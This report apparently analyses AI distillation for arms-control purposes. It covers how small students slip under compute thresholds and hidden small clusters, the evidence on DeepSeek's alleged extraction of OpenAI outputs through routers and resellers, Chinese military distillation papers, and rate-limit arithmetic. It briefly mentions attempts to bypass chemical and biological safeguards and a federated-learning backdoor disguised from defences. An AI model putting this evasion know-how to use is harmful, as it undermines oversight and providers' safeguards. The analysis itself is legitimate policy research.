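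| What the agency counts | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.5 × 10²¹: no oversight | 1.2 × 10²²: monitored |
| That, plus generating the answers | 3.1 × 10²¹: no oversight | 3.8 × 10²²: monitored |
| The student's training, times ten | 1.5 × 10²²: monitored | 1.2 × 10²³: banned |
| The student's training, plus that of a teacher trained with 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10²⁵: banned | About 10²⁵: banned |

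The last rule is too broad because it would count all of the teacher's training compute even if the student had learned from only a few hundred answers. It would therefore ban small university projects along with military ones. The agency could instead count a share of the teacher's compute based on the number of answers, but that share might be too small to put a small student over the threshold.

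The factor of ten gives more sensible results, but the evidence for it is so limited that a regulator could defend almost any factor between two and 50. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one set of experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation, a factor of 2.5. They also cite MiniMA, a student that took 50 times less computation than its teacher, and Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took ten times less than ChatGPT. Only the first comparison holds performance constant. In the other two, the student may have been worse than the model it was compared with.

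### Lowering the limits

The agency would have to lower its monitoring threshold to about 10²¹ FLOP to catch the smaller run without changing what it counts. If it lowered only the post-training ban, it would have to cut that limit by a factor of about 100. Either change might still miss useful students. The Shanghai team that distilled o1 improved a 72-billion-parameter model with 10,750 examples. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example and a single pass, that training took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400 of the current monitoring threshold.

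A limit that low would also cover a huge amount of ordinary work. Pistillo and Villalobos note that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. They conclude that regulators couldn't realistically track all fine-tuning, and propose counting it only when it uses more than 15% of the computation used to train the original model. They chose that figure because increasing computation by about 14% is enough to produce a statistically significant improvement in a model's predictions. But both runs here use less than 1% of the base model's assumed training computation, so the 15% threshold would exempt them along with the harmless fine-tuning it is meant to exempt.

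Instead of monitoring models, the agency could try to monitor chips more closely. Scher and colleagues say the limit on unmonitored clusters may need to drop to eight H100s, but a cluster of that size could still finish the smaller run in under six days. Barnett suggests a memory cap as one way to address training spread across many small sites. A cap below 512 gigabytes would make it harder to fully train a 32-billion-parameter student in one place, but a 7-billion-parameter student needs only about 112 gigabytes.

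Lower thresholds also make cheating harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They call the threshold at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. They expect monitoring of known chips to hold up fairly well as thresholds fall, because inspectors can check each chip individually. New chips should also remain traceable, because few companies can make them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

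Small data centres are hard to spot in satellite images because they look like ordinary buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses the sort of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sixteen H100s would draw about 16 kilowatts. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

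Sales records can help, but they have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 16-chip clusters.

Detection may be easier than these figures suggest. The 10,000-chip mark comes from a single piece of open research, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. But the figures leave out consumer graphics cards, which a ministry might use for a small student. And under the draft treaty the ministry wouldn't need to hide the smaller run, because both the run and the cluster would be legal.

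Progress in training methods will probably make this worse. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, lowering it when a model reaches a given score with less computation than before. If the panel counted only a student's own training, every good distilled student would look like a breakthrough in efficiency and push the threshold down towards sizes too small for inspectors to find. If the panel ignored students, the threshold would stay enforceable but wouldn't cover them.

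*A Narrow Path* sets no fixed compute threshold for post-training. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, developers would need a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however little computation they took. In principle, this could cover both runs. But the agency would still have to find out that the ministry had modified a model, and a three-day run on 16 chips would give it little chance to do so.

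### What thresholds are for

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds were never meant to catch every useful small model. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence while keeping the benefits of existing AI. They judge that models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and chose a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident. Pistillo and Villalobos describe thresholds as a way to pick out potentially dangerous models for closer attention. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has questioned whether computation is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that her criticism neglects the function thresholds can and should have. On this view, a threshold has not failed if a ministry trains a small model to sort intelligence reports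 without telling anyone.

This is a good defence of the draft treaty on its own terms. The ban on large training runs would largely freeze the supply of teachers and base models, which would limit how capable students could become. Copying an existing model's answers is also a poor way to build something far more capable than any existing model.

The defence is weaker for the looser proposals, under which developers could keep training better teachers up to 10²⁷ FLOP. Thresholds work because computation is a rough guide to ability, and distillation weakens that link. A student trained with 10²¹ FLOP can draw on abilities that its teacher and base model needed thousands of times more compute to acquire. We therefore can't infer much about the students of much larger models from the fact that models trained from scratch with 10²² FLOP have seemed harmless.

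Barnett argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Distillation adds to the case for this, because someone might be able to train a dangerous student on the answers of a model that is safe to query under supervision. The agency would then need to know who was querying the teacher and how much of its output they were collecting, and it could not learn this by counting FLOP.

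## What is known about DeepSeek's use of OpenAI outputs?

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, released a general model called V3 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at competition mathematics. American companies and officials have since accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs. Accusers often treat three claims as one: that DeepSeek's staff queried OpenAI's models, that DeepSeek trained on the answers, and that those answers explain R1's ability. The public evidence is fairly good for the first claim, thinner for the second and weak for the third.

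### The first accusations

The earliest reported evidence comes from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. In 2024, its security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI was more cautious, saying publicly that month that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek might have done so.

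The timing of Microsoft's observation matters because only data that DeepSeek collected before 20 January 2025 could have shaped the first R1. But Microsoft did not publish the amount of data or its reasons for linking the accounts to DeepSeek. Sacks did not publish his evidence either, and he may have been referring to the same observation, so the two claims may not be independent.

Later accounts often make the accusation sound firmer than it originally was. For example, FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says that both OpenAI and Microsoft claimed R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. API records can show that someone collected answers, but not how they used them.

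DeepSeek had another reason to query OpenAI's models, which was to test its own against them. Its researchers ran the safety test described earlier on R1, GPT-4o and o1, drawing on 2,232 prompt templates. Testing usually takes far fewer queries than building a large training set, so the volume Microsoft saw would help distinguish the two.

### DeepSeek's account

R1-Zero, the early version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, reasoned well but wrote badly and mixed languages. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek began by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand worked examples, which it called cold-start data. Its January 2025 paper listed several ways of collecting these examples, including "directly prompting models" for detailed answers (quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*). The passage did not name the models.

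DeepSeek's January 2025 description of R1's cold-start data does not identify OpenAI as a source, but it is vague enough to leave room for suspicion. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and that a DeepSeek paper described using "external data" to improve it.

DeepSeek gave more detail in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to the supplement, the researchers filtered R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and had V3 tidy up the reasoning and summaries. Human annotators helped set the style and check the results. The researchers name only DeepSeek's own models in describing this process.

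DeepSeek's researchers write that they trained V3-Base, the base model for both V3 and R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. The researchers deny intentionally adding OpenAI-generated data during the "cooldown", the final part of pre-training, when developers often use their best data.

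Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told their paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure R1 had not used OpenAI's examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate it suggested DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

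DeepSeek's denial is specific, and a lie in that setting could badly damage its reputation. The denial still rests on DeepSeek's word, because the company has not published the training data. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing how it acquired data, and found that it had not fully explained the data used to get from V3 to R1. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* describes a critique that also faults the study for opaque disclosure and for being hard to reproduce.

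DeepSeek's denial covers only pre-training and copied reasoning examples. R1's main fine-tuning set also contained about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning, such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek reused some of these from the set it had used to fine-tune V3. If OpenAI's ordinary answers had entered that older set, the denial could still be true.

### OpenAI's memo to Congress

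OpenAI made more detailed allegations in a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. The company described accounts that it linked to DeepSeek employees. It said the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation and had disguised their access with third-party routers, which pass requests on to a model and can hide who sent them. FDD adds that the memo mentioned unauthorised resellers and possible attempts to get around ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons.

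The memo is stronger evidence of querying than anything from January 2025, because OpenAI identified a group of people and a method. OpenAI was well placed to notice automated requests on its own servers. Linking those requests to DeepSeek employees is harder, since routers and resellers can hide a customer's identity. Outsiders cannot check the link without the account records. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it competes with DeepSeek and had proposed government measures against distillation.

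Other companies' reports make the alleged querying more credible. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek that month, based on activity on its own service, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios warned in April that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. His wording leaves open how closely they match.

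The memo gives less support to the accusation about the first R1, because it mainly concerns DeepSeek's conduct in the year after that release. Bloomberg described the purpose of that conduct as training R1's successor. If DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models in 2025, it may well have done so in 2024, but that is an inference from later behaviour.

### The American agencies' advisory

The US government published its own account, written by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, on 8 September 2026. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account so far.

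In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accuse DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests. They say DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1. The agencies are therefore claiming that DeepSeek trained on the answers as well as collecting them.

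The agencies may have good reasons for saying this. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI can interview witnesses and obtain company records. But in their passage on DeepSeek, the agencies do not explain how they know what the company trained on. The passage's only footnote supports a figure for DeepSeek's training costs. The agencies may also have relied partly on the American companies' reports, in which case the advisory is not fully independent confirmation of them.

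The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 named models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The dates are a clear problem, because most of these models came out after the first R1 and some came out after mid-2025. The table compares ten of them with the next release in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 families.

| Models that the agencies name | Public release | Next V3 or R1 release |
|---|---|---|
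| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | Updated V3, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Updated R1, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
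| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not the names of OpenAI products. The agencies probably mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. So at most three of the 12 models were on sale before the first R1 was released.

Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of the discrepancy. The Gemini previews could have contributed to the May 2025 update of R1, and after that update some developers accused DeepSeek of drawing on Gemini, according to FDD. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to V3.2. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, so the dates and the list cannot both be right unless DeepSeek had access to those models before release. Those three models and Grok 4 also came out too late for the May update, the last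 release under the R1 name.

The most likely explanation may be careless drafting. Someone could have taken a list of every model DeepSeek had queried and attached it to the company's two best-known products, without carefully matching each source of data to the model it supposedly trained. That mistake would not affect the central accusation.

The list also omits o1. Many people suspected that R1 had learned its reasoning from o1, although a customer could have copied only o1's answers and summaries. The agencies say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the specific abilities they list are mostly in areas such as legal work, writing, answering questions and acting as an assistant. They list mathematics for Moonshot AI but not for DeepSeek.

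The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the true cost of the distilled data. But that figure is for the December 2024 version of V3, so data from models released in 2025 could not have affected it. The API fees would also have been small, since a billion tokens would cost $10,000 at the $10 per million assumed earlier. Any large saving would have come from research that DeepSeek did not have to do, which is much harder to price.

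### Could OpenAI's answers explain R1?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is a poor guide, because the stage of training at which the answers were used would matter more than their number. A few billion tokens of answers would have been a tiny addition to the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3-Base, but could have filled most of R1's main fine-tuning set, which contained only about 4.3 billion.

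DeepSeek's published scores help to show what each stage could have contributed. Unlike R1-Zero, V3 and R1 had worked examples to imitate after pre-training.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
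| ArenaHard, open-ended requests | 85.5 | 53.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero nearly matched R1 at mathematics and beat it at science. Even if DeepSeek had secretly put OpenAI's answers into R1's fine-tuning set, those answers could explain little of R1's performance in these two subjects. They could explain more of its programming ability, although further reinforcement learning probably accounts for some of R1's improvement over R1-Zero in that area.

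Fine-tuning data probably mattered most for following instructions and answering open-ended requests. V3 was already good at both, so R1 may have learned much of this from the fine-tuning examples it shared with V3. That makes V3's fine-tuning set the most interesting place to look for OpenAI's answers. This also loosely fits the agencies' list, which emphasizes writing and assistance.

OpenAI's outputs could also have helped before reinforcement learning, through the web pages in V3-Base's training data. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes gets the right answer. V3-Base was a strong starting point, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that its training data may be part of the reason. OpenAI's outputs could have contributed in this way without anyone at DeepSeek querying an OpenAI model.

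To address this possibility, DeepSeek's researchers tested Qwen2-Math-7B. They reasoned that it could not have been trained on traces from a reasoning model, because Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before the first version of o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, whose questions did not exist when Alibaba released the base model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

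So reinforcement learning can substantially improve a model's reasoning without examples from o1. The test is less informative about how R1 got so good, because the model tested was much smaller than R1 and scored far lower. It also does not rule out help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already on the web by August 2024.

### What an inspector could have checked

An international inspector might have had no right to investigate R1, depending on the treaty. Pre-training V3-Base, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. That is over three times the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training, but below the limits in the other three plans that set numerical ones. One pass through R1's main fine-tuning set would have taken just under 10²¹ FLOP, about a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.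 If the treaty's technical body had treated that stage as a separate run, DeepSeek would not have had to report it.

An inspector with access could have tested the claim about queries mainly by checking OpenAI's logs and payment records. Where DeepSeek's staff had used routers or resellers, the inspector would also have needed those firms' records, and some firms would presumably have refused to provide them.

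Checking whether OpenAI's answers entered training would have required DeepSeek's files. An inspector could have searched the fine-tuning sets for passages that matched answers in OpenAI's logs. The files' source addresses and collection dates could then have helped distinguish answers bought through an API from those copied from a public web page. Many matches with answers sent to DeepSeek-linked accounts would have been very strong evidence. Finding none would have been less conclusive, because DeepSeek could have deleted files or had another model rewrite the answers, much as V3 rewrote R1-Zero's solutions.

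To measure how much the answers contributed, the inspector would have had to remove them and train the model again. This might have been affordable for R1. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, according to Scientific American, and a second run without the suspect examples should have cost about the same. To remove OpenAI's answers from the web data, somebody would first have had to identify which of the base model's 14.8 trillion training tokens an OpenAI model had written. The base model would then have had to be retrained too, for roughly another $6 million.

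## Have militaries trained models on foreign models' outputs?

At least one military unit has reported training a model on a foreign model's outputs. The accusations against DeepSeek concern a company, so they don't show whether any armed force has done what the ministry in the earlier example planned. The best public evidence on that comes from two linked reviews of Chinese research, published a day apart in July 2026. Only a few of the cases they describe closely resemble the ministry's plan.

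### Two reviews of overlapping papers

The first review, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), examined dozens of academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, published it on 30 July. The next day, Reuters published *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), which covered more than 80 papers and patents.

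Adding the two totals would count many papers twice. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers in the Reuters review, and Jamestown shared its research with Reuters before publication. Reuters then verified the academic literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases, according to Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Reuters article is therefore more a check on Cheung's work than an independent finding.

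Cheung estimates that Chinese journals typically publish work one to two years after researchers do it, so these papers describe experiments on American models from 2023 and 2024. He concludes that they show a minimum for what Chinese institutions can do now. That seems reasonable, since researchers have probably moved on to better teacher models and an army has good reasons to keep its best work out of journals. But some of the published experiments may have led to nothing useful.

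### Unit 96941 and the code summaries

The clearest case is *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by six researchers from Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Programmers often attach a one-sentence summary to each piece of code so that colleagues can see what it does. Chatbots write these summaries well, but a programmer who uses one has to send the code to the chatbot's owner. You, Liu and colleagues call that owner an untrusted third party and write that many organisations cannot accept this.

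The researchers trained a small open-source model, with 350 million parameters, on summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They report that it was comparable to GPT-3.5 at this one task. Reuters adds that the unit considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information, and that the small model was to run entirely inside Chinese military networks.

Reuters calls Unit 96941 a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that service uses unit numbers beginning with 96. *中国におけるロケット軍建設* (千綿, 2025), by a Japanese defence official, lists more than 30 Rocket Force units with such numbers. Both could be right, since a missile force may well have its own intelligence and cyber staff.

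Reuters also reports that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code. This is hard to reconcile with the project's purpose, because the researchers wanted to avoid sending such code to OpenAI. Their abstract mentions no military code. They more likely trained the student model on summaries of public code and intended to use only the finished model on sensitive code.

An earlier American study, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), makes this more plausible. It describes what appears to be the same experiment, done at the University of Notre Dame. The Chinese abstract follows the Notre Dame abstract almost sentence by sentence, with the same teacher and the same size of student. Cheung quotes the unit's finding, which matches Notre Dame's, that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision.

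In June 2023, Su and McMillan used GPT-3.5 to write one-sentence descriptions of 2.15 million pieces of Java code, most of them from public software projects. They then fine-tuned a small model, already trained on Java, on these descriptions. Fifteen programmers compared the two models' descriptions of 450 pieces of code and preferred GPT-3.5's 52% of the time and the small model's 46% of the time.

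The teacher made a difference. In a separate test, programmers preferred GPT-3.5's summaries to those written by the software's own developers in 80% of comparisons. Su and McMillan also trained one student on 170,000 of GPT-3.5's summaries and another on the same number written by people. Programmers preferred the summaries from the student trained on GPT-3.5's output 71% of the time, although they did not rate them significantly higher for accuracy, completeness or concision.

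Su and McMillan published GPT-3.5's answers as a dataset, so Unit 96941 could have trained its student model without querying OpenAI. The small Java model was also public, so the model Reuters calls domestic may have originated at Notre Dame.

### How closely the case fits the ministry's plan

However the unit got its data, an international agency would have had little chance of noticing the project. Su and McMillan trained their student model in 10.5 hours, apparently on a single workstation graphics card. Even at the card's top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, the training would have used about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the monitoring threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

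OpenAI, the teacher's owner, might not have noticed either. If the unit queried GPT-3.5 directly, it could have sent only public code, and its requests would have looked like ordinary programming work. If it used the published dataset, OpenAI's logs would contain only the university's requests. Published datasets are a serious problem for any plan that relies on the teacher's owner to detect distillation, because one customer can collect the answers and anyone can train on them later.

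Outsiders know about the project only because the unit published a paper, and a treaty that penalised such work would give military researchers a reason to stop publishing.

This case is an imperfect example, because the draft treaty would not have required any state to declare an existing model like GPT-3.5, and a model that summarizes Java code is far from a planning assistant. But the method would suit other narrow tasks where the ministry can train the student model on public examples and use it on secret ones.

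### Cases with and without a foreign teacher

Many of the other papers are about shrinking a model to fit cheaper hardware, and the teacher model may be the engineers' own. The table lists the main cases, as reported by Cheung and Reuters.

| Researchers | Teacher | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | Summarises code |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Reasons step by step |
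| North University of China | Claude 3 Haiku | Classifies text for social media monitoring |
| PLA National University of Defence Technology | No foreign model named | Analyses video on drones |
| Academy of Military Sciences | No foreign model named | Recognises targets in simulated naval operations |
| China Electronics Technology Group | Apparently a Chinese model | Recognises faces on street cameras |

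The Xidian team worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They collected eight InstructGPT answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. People with security ties were therefore distilling a foreign model, but they aimed to improve general reasoning and did not build the student model for a particular police or military job.

Researchers at North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used synthetic examples written by Claude to train a model that sorts text. They proposed using it to monitor social media and moderate content. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and that it monitors for violations. Neither review explains how the researchers got access to Claude.

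The drone and naval models have a more obvious military use than any of these. The drone model is meant to support navigation and targeting when communications are cut. But as far as the reviews show, it wasn't trained on the outputs of a foreign developer's model. An agency with authority over models distilled from declared models would have authority over the drone model only if a state had declared the larger image model used to train it.

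Unit 96941 is the only military unit that either review describes as having trained a student model on the answers of a named American model.

ChatBIT, a better-known Chinese military model, is a different case because it inherited the weights of a foreign model, Meta's Llama. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues collected online. The six researchers' institutes include two that belong to the Academy of Military Sciences. Meta said the PLA had no authorisation to use Llama, according to Pomfret and Pang (2024). Even a narrow rule about modified copies would cover ChatBIT if a state had declared Llama.

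### Checking the footnotes

Several of the papers Cheung cites do not seem to support the claims he cites them for. Three of the citations appear to be mixed up. He cites a paper on classifying text with limited hardware for a claim about removing watermarks, a paper on hidden commands in images for the classifier trained with Claude, and a paper on watermark attacks for an experiment with hidden commands in pictures of tanks and warships. Judging by the titles, each paper fits one of the other two claims, so the claims themselves may be sound.

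A fourth, more serious problem is that a paper Cheung cites has little to do with secretly copying a commercial model. He writes that researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China tried to make distillation attacks harder to detect, but their paper is about attacks on federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model together. A dishonest participant can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off. The researchers used distillation to make the tampered model look more normal to the system's defences.

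Cheung also credits a state-owned electronics institute with building tools for intelligence collection and malware detection, but the paper he cites is a survey of other people's work. In another case, air force researchers and others distilled several models into a stand-in for a closed model, then built tools to attack the stand-in. Cheung takes this as preparation for distilling closed models. From his description and the paper's title, the distillation looks more like a step towards an attack.

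These errors weaken the broader argument more than the main case. Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. The Xidian paper partly fits this claim because it is about step-by-step reasoning, but Unit 96941 used one-sentence summaries, which contain no reasoning steps. In his own study, Cheung concludes more mildly that distillation of Western models plays an important but not decisive role in Chinese AI.

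### From papers to working systems

Neither review identifies a distilled model that a Chinese military unit has put into service. Researchers publish for many reasons, including promotion, and a model that works in a paper may never be used outside the laboratory. Cheung writes that distilled models are "either already being used, or are proposed to be used" in security and military work, but this wording does not specify which applies to any given model.

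Tenders are somewhat better evidence than papers because they show that a military wants to buy something. In an earlier review of Chinese military documents, however, Reuters found a PLA tender for AI-powered robot dogs but could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it (Taipei Times, 2025).

Recorded Future (2025) judges that the PLA uses foreign language models for intelligence work, very likely including OpenAI's and Meta's. This makes distillation more plausible, because staff with access to a model can save its answers. But using a model to summarise a report, for example, is different from training another model on its outputs.

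Chinese armed forces may also have less need to train models on American models' outputs than they did in 2023. Recorded Future thinks they very likely also use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, has filed a patent for using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. A military developer can download DeepSeek's weights and modify them directly. If DeepSeek's models were trained on OpenAI's outputs, some of what they learned could reach a military system without any soldier or contractor querying an American company's model. A rule on distilled models would then have to specify how many successive generations of distillation it covers.

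Military researchers in China also see distillation as a threat to their own models. In January 2026, a team at the PLA's Army Engineering University described how an outsider could reconstruct a model's abilities from its public outputs and proposed ways to hide the information those outputs reveal. China might therefore have some interest in rules against unauthorised distillation.

### Other countries

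Both reviews cover only China, so they can't show whether its armed forces distil models more than others do. Military distillation of a domestic model would also attract less publicity, because the model's owner would have no reason to complain.

The United States has the means to distill domestic models. By July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An American military service might want a small student model for aircraft or ships with poor connections, but the contracts alone are not evidence that anyone has built one. A service that can run the original model on a secure network may also have little reason to build a weaker copy.

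Another known American example is Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the company Scale AI fine-tuned for national-security work and announced in November 2024. Meta had approved such uses that month. Defense Llama is closer to ChatBIT than to Unit 96941's student because it carries over Llama's weights.

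## Can rate limits and usage monitoring stop or reveal distillation?

A company that sells API access can make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer uses, checking who its customers are, refusing whole countries, looking for suspicious accounts, hiding its model's reasoning, and giving suspected distillers worse answers. Usage limits would barely slow a ministry down. Monitoring works better and has exposed some very large campaigns by Chinese companies, but a small military project would be much harder to spot. An international agency would also depend on the company to share its findings.

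### How long it takes to collect the answers

A rate limit is the most that an account can use in a given time, usually counted in requests and tokens per minute. The time needed to collect a training set is

$$\text{minutes} = \frac{\text{tokens needed}}{\text{tokens per minute} \times \text{number of accounts}}$$

The smaller of the two training runs described earlier used 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens. At 400,000 tokens a minute, one account would need 10,000 minutes, which is about seven days.

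That rate is realistic. Anthropic's documentation page *Rate limits* lists a limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5 on Start, the lowest standard tier. But Anthropic also caps each customer's monthly spending, which restricts small customers much more than the rate limit does. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, so four billion tokens would cost $80,000. The table ignores the cost of the questions, which are usually much shorter than the answers.

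| Tier | Output tokens per minute | Time at that rate | Monthly spending cap | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400,000 | 7 days | $500 | 160 months |
| Build | 1,000,000 | 3 days | $1,000 | 80 months |
| Scale | 2,000,000 | 33 hours | $200,000 | Within one month |

A ministry with a single Start account would use up its monthly allowance in about an hour. It would need 160 such accounts, or one on the Scale tier, to finish within a month. Anthropic automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they build a history of use, and customers can also ask for higher limits. Large customers can negotiate contracts with no spending cap.

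OpenAI's limits are looser. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer who has bought $500 of credit in total can use 40 million tokens a minute on the company's main models and spend $200,000 a month. That customer could collect four billion tokens in 100 minutes at full speed, or in about three and a half hours if it increased its traffic as gradually as OpenAI advises.

Spending caps have more effect on very large projects. The larger run described earlier used 16 million exchanges of 4,000 tokens, or 64 billion tokens. If all of these were Opus 5.5 output, they would cost about $1.28 million, which one Scale account would need more than six months to spend. A developer in a hurry would have to use several accounts or sign a contract, and either could attract attention.

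Small projects fit easily within the caps. The Shanghai team that distilled o1 began one of its experiments with about 5,000 answers. If each answer were 5,000 tokens long, a Start account could buy that many from Opus 5.5 in about an hour for $500.

### Why providers can't just lower the limits

A provider that wanted four billion tokens to take a year to collect would have to limit each account to about 7,600 tokens a minute, less than 2% of the current Start limit. The ministry could cut the time back to a week by using 52 accounts, while ordinary businesses would still be held to the new limit.

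Four billion tokens is not a lot for a business. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that more than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens through its API, and nearly 200 had passed a trillion. At 7,600 tokens a minute, 10 billion would take two and a half years and a trillion 250 years. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that the heaviest user at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, or four billion every 29 hours. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dresser, writes in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that its APIs process more than 15 billion tokens a minute, so the ministry's whole training set would be about 16 seconds of traffic.

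These figures probably include the text customers send as well as the answers they receive, so the comparison is rough. But the difference is so large that no volume limit could block the ministry without also blocking ordinary customers.

### Identity checks and regional bans

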